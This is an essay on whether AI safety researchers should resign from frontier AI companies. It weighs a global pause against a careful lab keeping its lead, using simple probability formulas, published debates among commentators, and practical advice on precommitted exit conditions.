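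Mowshowitz summarises Alexander's case before arguing against it. Alexander thinks a global pause (Plan A) would be best but probably won't happen, so a large share of good outcomes will come through Plan C. Plan A needs public awareness, informed politicians and ways to verify an agreement, while Plan C needs people inside the leading companies who care about alignment. Alexander thinks resignations remove those people and that SURA may even hurt the chances of Plan A. He would rather people campaigned for a pause and also prepared for not getting one.

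Alexander had earlier made fun of people who confuse a mutual pause with a unilateral one. In his dialogue *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a supporter keeps proposing a mutual, enforceable pause with China, and an opponent keeps replying that America would be foolish to pause alone. By October 2026, Alexander was arguing with people who did want careful companies to stop alone.

### Stopping for a month

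Geoffrey Irving, who worked with Christiano at OpenAI on having AI systems debate before a human judge, thinks Alexander argued against a weak version of a unilateral pause. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) describes a version to which Alexander's objections mostly don't apply. In this version, a company stops its frontier training runs, and perhaps its smaller capabilities experiments too. It defines the pause to suit its own teams, moves the affected staff to alignment and product work instead of dismissing them, and resumes training if no other company follows.

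By stopping for a month, the company would lose some of its lead, but not all of it. Suppose the chance of a wider pause is 20%, and the chance of a good outcome is 90% with a wider pause and 60% without one. If the month's stop lowers that 60% to 59%, it has to raise the chance of a wider pause by about 2.6 percentage points to be worthwhile. That seems possible for a leading company, because its rivals and government would certainly notice. The alignment work done in that month would also reduce the harm to the chance of a good outcome.

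Irving also disputes that a conditional promise is always easier for a company than a pause. A company can simply stop a training run, but to keep a promise to stop when rivals stop, it must interpret ambiguous evidence about what those rivals are doing and how they will respond. Irving doesn't think companies tend to act on evidence like that.

Most safety staff can't halt their company's AI development themselves, but they can ask for a limited pause before deciding whether to resign. The answer would also help them decide, because a company that refuses to stop for even a month, with an agreed date for resuming, is unlikely to accept a much longer pause when its lead is smaller.

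### When a resignation would help

Let $p$ be the chance of a pause, $a$ the chance of a good outcome with one, and $c$ the chance of a good outcome without one. The overall chance of a good outcome is then $pa + (1 - p)c$. If a resignation adds $d$ to the chance of a pause and takes $e$ from the chance of a good outcome without one, it helps when

$$d(a - c) > (1 - p - d)\,e$$

The left side is the gain from making a pause more likely. The right side is the damage to Plan C, which matters only if there is no pause.

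Suppose again that $p$ is 20% and $a$ is 90%, and that resigning raises the chance of a pause by one percentage point. For someone who puts $c$ at 60%, resigning helps if it lowers $c$ by less than about 0.4 percentage points. For someone who puts $c$ at 10%, the limit is about 1 point. So people who are more pessimistic about alignment without a pause have more reason to leave.

The next table extends these invented figures to show the largest loss to Plan C, in percentage points, that a one-point gain in the chance of a pause would justify.

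| Chance of a pause | Good outcome without a pause: 60% | 30% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.32 | 0.64 | 0.85 |
| 20% | 0.38 | 0.76 | 1.01 |
| 50% | 0.61 | 1.22 | 1.63 |

Few individuals could change the chance of a pause by a whole percentage point. But for small effects, the ratio of $e$ to $d$ is what matters, so the table is still a good guide for someone whose resignation would have a thousandth of the effect. The table also shows that people can agree on what a resignation would do and still disagree about whether to resign.

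The dispute is partly about whether the two effects conflict. Mowshowitz thinks raising public awareness and convincing company staff each help both plans, to different degrees. He accepts that extreme forms of SURA could hurt Plan C but expects reasonable ones to help it, though he isn't sure. If he is right, $e$ is negative, and a resignation that makes a pause more likely is worthwhile on any estimate of $c$. If Alexander is right that SURA also makes a pause less likely, $d$ is negative, and leaving does harm through both effects.

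Jacob Coxon's resignation gives Mowshowitz some support, since it led staff at several companies to press their executives to slow down. Plan C needs this kind of influence inside the companies. But the resignation worked partly because Evan Hubinger and others stayed and backed him up. If everyone who agreed with Coxon had resigned with him, the news would have been bigger, but fewer people would have been left to press the executives. The first few resignations may therefore help both plans while later ones damage Plan C, and no single pair of values for $d$ and $e$ would fit everyone.

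### How likely Plan C is to work

Oliver Habryka argued with Alexander about the value of $c$. Alexander said a really good version of Plan C had more than a 90% chance of working. Habryka found it "extremely wild" to expect one group to solve alignment with a lead of six to twelve months.

Alexander puts the overall chance of catastrophe at 25%. He thought a really good Plan C would carry a little under half that risk, because it would be a much better world than the one he expects. The two statements are roughly consistent, but the 90% applies to a favourable version of the plan. A researcher deciding whether to leave should use the average over the versions that might happen, including those in which the careful company has a lead of a few weeks. If Alexander's 25% is right, and a pause has a 20% chance of happening and a 90% chance of ending well, $c$ is about 71%. A one-point gain in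 the chance of a pause would then justify a loss of only 0.24 points in $c$, so his opposition to quitting fits his own estimate of the risk.

Mowshowitz gives several reasons why that estimate might be far too optimistic. He agrees with Alexander that success would mean a series of stopgaps that hold until AI systems can do the alignment research themselves. But he thinks the method may not work even if carried out well, and that the companies would probably carry it out badly. Even if they aligned their systems, people might still use them in ways that lead to disaster. These doubts compound, so if the method has a 70% chance of working, the company a 60% chance of carrying it out and the world a 70% chance of using the result well, the chance of all three is only 29%.

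He also rejects an argument for optimism that he attributes to Alexander, in which models "inherit" virtue by learning to imitate people. That theory implies that a model would be virtuous after pretraining until later training corrupted it, an idea he calls highly misleading at best.

Part of Habryka's objection is about who gets to decide, rather than probabilities. He accused Alexander of supporting a strategy in which "you and your friends" build godlike machines and bet everything on them. Someone could expect Plan C to work and still think that a few companies have no right to make that bet for everyone else. The formula leaves this out because it counts only whether the outcome is good.

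### Whether Plan C is fair to everyone else

Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, has admired Alexander since his teens and uses Alexander's own earlier writing to argue against Plan C. In an essay from the 2010s, Alexander called violence a "symmetric" weapon because it works as well for bad people as for good ones, and logical argument an asymmetric one because in good conditions it favours whoever is right. Buterin draws from such essays the rule that people should treat others in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same.

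Buterin argues that Plan C fails that test because anyone who believes they are the good side can use its reasoning, including a nationalist who wants America to dominate AI or a company that overestimates how careful it is. He says the plan makes perfect sense to the people following it. But he thinks conflicts are usually between people who each have good reason to think they are right, so a plan to win before the others become dangerous can ruin things for everyone.

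Alexander answered that he would much rather bargain. His first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments, and his second is a pause among the most careful companies. If bargaining fails, he doesn't think the next step is to ask the better side to surrender. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes Alexander's comparisons. Alexander thinks both American parties lie constantly, but he supports the Democrats as the lesser evil and wouldn't ask their candidates to drop out. He hates war but wouldn't ask Ukrainian soldiers to desert. He would like every country to give up nuclear weapons, but he wouldn't want one country to do so alone while its enemies keep theirs.

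Ben Pace, who helps run LessWrong with Habryka, responded with comparisons of his own. In one, drug cartels are arming to overthrow Mexico's government, and another group of citizens arms to overthrow it first, promising to arrest the cartels and restore democracy afterwards. The government stops the cartels, and Pace asks whether it should reward the second group or arrest them too.

These comparisons lead to different answers because they depend on different assumptions about the danger. In Alexander's examples the better side can safely win, as a Ukrainian victory wouldn't destroy Ukraine. In another of Pace's examples, firing more than 100 nuclear weapons would kill everyone, so a country that builds a huge arsenal to get ahead of a worse one adds to the danger. A frontier developer is like Ukraine if its own system would probably be safe, and like Pace's country if it probably wouldn't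 be. People who disagree about $c$ will therefore find different analogies natural.

The Mexican example also puts the reader in charge of a government that can stop both groups, whereas nobody in Alexander's examples has that power. A legislator might reasonably follow Pace and restrict every company, but an employee with no influence over the law is more like Alexander's soldier.

### "Someone else would do it"

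Mowshowitz says he isn't a deontologist, someone who thinks certain acts are wrong whatever their consequences. He still calls racing to superintelligence in present conditions "rather deontologically evil", and says that people may decide to do it anyway but shouldn't pretend it is something else. His rule against racing is therefore very strong but not absolute, which leaves room to argue about whether the benefits outweigh the harms.

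Alexander replied to the moral charge by comparing working at a frontier developer to paying to use its models, which also supports the race. The comparison appalled Mowshowitz. He thinks building a dangerous technology is very different from adding slightly to its sales, and he sees the comparison as a version of the old excuse that if one person doesn't do something evil, somebody else will.

The philosopher Bernard Williams described a similar case in 1973. George, a chemist who badly needs work, could get a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons, which he opposes. If he refuses, the job will go to someone without such scruples, who will probably push the research along faster. If only consequences count, George should obviously take the job. Williams didn't think the answer was obvious, because this reasoning treats George's deepest commitments as one more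 item to add up and ignores the fact that he would be the one doing the research.

The excuse that someone else would do the job anyway is a weak moral defence, since almost anyone on a large project could use it. It matters more as a prediction, but then it supports staying only if the replacement would do the job worse. If someone equally good would take over a safety researcher's work, the company loses nothing when the researcher leaves.

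Suppose a researcher's work adds 0.01 percentage points to $c$, and a replacement would do 80% as well. Leaving then lowers $c$ by 0.002 points. Suppose also that a pause has a 20% chance of happening, and that the chance of success is 90% with a pause and 60% without one. A public resignation then makes up for the loss if it raises the chance of a pause by about 0.005 percentage points. If nobody could replace the researcher, it would need to raise the chance by about 0.027 points. Being easy to replace is therefore a reason to leave, provided that the resignation still attracts attention. But the people who attract the most attention are often senior staff, who are the hardest to replace.

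What the researcher does next matters too. If work outside the company adds 0.004 points, the researcher and the replacement together add 0.012 points, more than the 0.010 the researcher added alone. But the replacement may have come from an independent group. If that person was already adding 0.004 points there, the total has fallen from 0.014 to 0.012. A company that pays far more than its rivals or any nonprofit can usually fill a vacancy, but it often does so by hiring from an organization that can't fill the resulting one.

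Safety researchers can also become harder to replace when many of them refuse jobs together. A company with three qualified applicants for each safety job can fill every post until more than two-thirds of the applicants refuse. Each refusal before that point has almost no direct effect, but each one after it leaves a post empty. Remmelt Ellen therefore reasonably objected to treating the choice as one person's decision, though a collective refusal works only if most applicants join it.

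### Different jobs, different answers

80,000 Hours has struggled to give a single recommendation. Its review of jobs at leading AI companies, first published in 2023, concluded "it's complicated". A year earlier, it had asked anonymous experts whether people worried about AI should take jobs that advance capabilities, and their answers varied widely. In July 2024 a critic asked it to stop listing jobs at OpenAI, citing the exit agreements and the broken promise of computing power, but it kept listing safety and security jobs there. This treats the role as more important than the employer. SURA takes the opposite position and asks alignment researchers to leave along with everyone else.

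People disagree most about capabilities jobs. Most critics of the companies consider these jobs the worst choice, because the work brings dangerous systems closer. Under Plan C, the same work is harmful at a careless company but useful at the most careful one, which needs a lead so that it has time to work on safety. So the safety case for a pretraining researcher to stay at Anthropic depends on the argument that the most careful company should be in front. A capabilities researcher who has doubts could ask for a transfer to safety work before resigning, especially at Anthropic, which has been moving technical staff into it.

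Safety researchers have a better case for staying, but its strength depends on the project. Someone who studies how models deceive their trainers, publishes the results and needs access to unreleased models would lose a lot by leaving. But as Wei Dai argued, working on a safeguard the company must finish before a launch may mainly bring the launch forward. Staff can find out which description fits their work by asking what would have happened to the last release if their team hadn't existed.

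Security work is useful whichever plan the world follows. In Plan C, a thief who copies the leading model erases the lead that was supposed to provide extra time. During a pause, a stolen model would let someone outside the agreement continue from where the others stopped. But companies also need good security for commercial reasons and can hire engineers who have never thought about extinction risk, so someone worried about that risk may add less in this job than the importance of the work suggests.

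The value of a policy job depends almost entirely on what the company wants from governments. An employee can do a lot of good by helping the company support a binding law, because legislators pay attention when a company asks for limits on itself. But an employee can also use the same skills to weaken the law. Outsiders can partly check what the company wants by comparing its public statements with the amendments it requests. A policy employee who isn't allowed to see those amendments has reason to worry.

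### What surveys can and can't settle

*AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) uses survey evidence to dispute the view that companies invented the fear of extinction to sell their products. Alexander cites Katja Grace and colleagues' 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at big AI conferences. Most were academics with no company affiliation. More than half put the chance of human extinction, or a similarly permanent loss of control, at 10% or higher, and 72% wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority. Alexander thinks the figures would be higher now.

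These were AI researchers in general, and someone who fears extinction might either join Anthropic to prevent it or protest outside its offices. In 2021 Rob Bensinger of MIRI asked 117 people who worked on long-term risks from AI, including staff at OpenAI and DeepMind, how likely it was that the future would be drastically worse because AI systems didn't do what their operators intended. Only 44 replied. The median answer was 30%, but answers varied enormously. Since $c$ so strongly affects whether leaving helps, specialists with the same values could easily reach opposite conclusions.

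The company employees' letter of July 2026 is only a rough guide to what safety staff think, because it didn't cover whether they would accept a pause that their own company had to begin. In a useful survey, researchers would put that question to safety staff inside and outside the companies, and ask those who had left whether they regretted leaving.

### Deciding in advance when to leave

Researchers who take a company job can prepare for the possibility that it will change their judgement. Jason suggested several precautions to Elmore, including exit conditions announced in advance. Making these precautions work several years later is hard, because the researcher may no longer want them to.

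An exit condition should describe something an outsider could recognise. "I will leave if the company becomes reckless" depends on the researcher's own judgement, which the job may have changed. A recruit to OpenAI's Superalignment team in 2023 could instead have decided to leave if the team had received less than 2% of the promised computing power after six months. The team would have known whether this had happened, and managers would have found it harder to explain away than a general worry about priorities.

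A condition for resigning can be clear and still be a poor one. Someone who joined Anthropic in 2024 might have promised to leave if it dropped its commitment to pause. They would then have had to resign in February 2026 over a change that Williams and Freund disliked at first and later viewed more favourably. A condition might work better as a trigger for a serious review, with resignation as the default unless the researcher can persuade someone outside the company that there is a good reason to stay.

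Some evidence from other settings suggests that this kind of planning helps. People tend to keep putting money into a choice they have already made. In a 1992 experiment by Itamar Simonson and Barry Staw, participants who had invested in a product that was doing badly did this less if they had first set a minimum target and agreed to reconsider if the product missed it. A written exit condition works in much the same way, but the participants did not have friends, salaries or a sense of purpose at stake, as real employees do.

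Putting money behind a promise also seems to help, at least for the few people willing to do it. Xavier Giné, Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman offered smokers in the Philippines an account in which they could deposit money that they would lose if they failed a nicotine test six months later. Only 11% signed up, but smokers who received the offer were about three percentage points more likely to pass the test than those who didn't. A researcher could similarly leave money with a friend, who would give it to a cause the researcher dislikes if the researcher ignored their own condition. Judging by the smokers, few researchers would do this, and those who did might be the ones who needed it least.

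Savings should make it easier for an employee to leave, but only if they are available to spend. Shares that haven't vested, or that the employee can't yet sell, won't cover the rent, and they are worth least when the company is in trouble, which may be when a worried employee wants to leave. A year's living expenses in a bank account would be safer. The employee could also avoid commitments, such as a large mortgage, that only the company's salary can support.

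An outside adviser is useful only if the employee can speak freely, but the employee's contract will usually forbid discussing unreleased models or internal arguments. This is another reason to base exit conditions on facts that are public or that the employee may legally share. The adviser should not own shares in the company or want to work there. It would also help if the adviser had thought from the start that the job was a mistake, because a friend who approved of it has a reason to keep believing it was a good idea.
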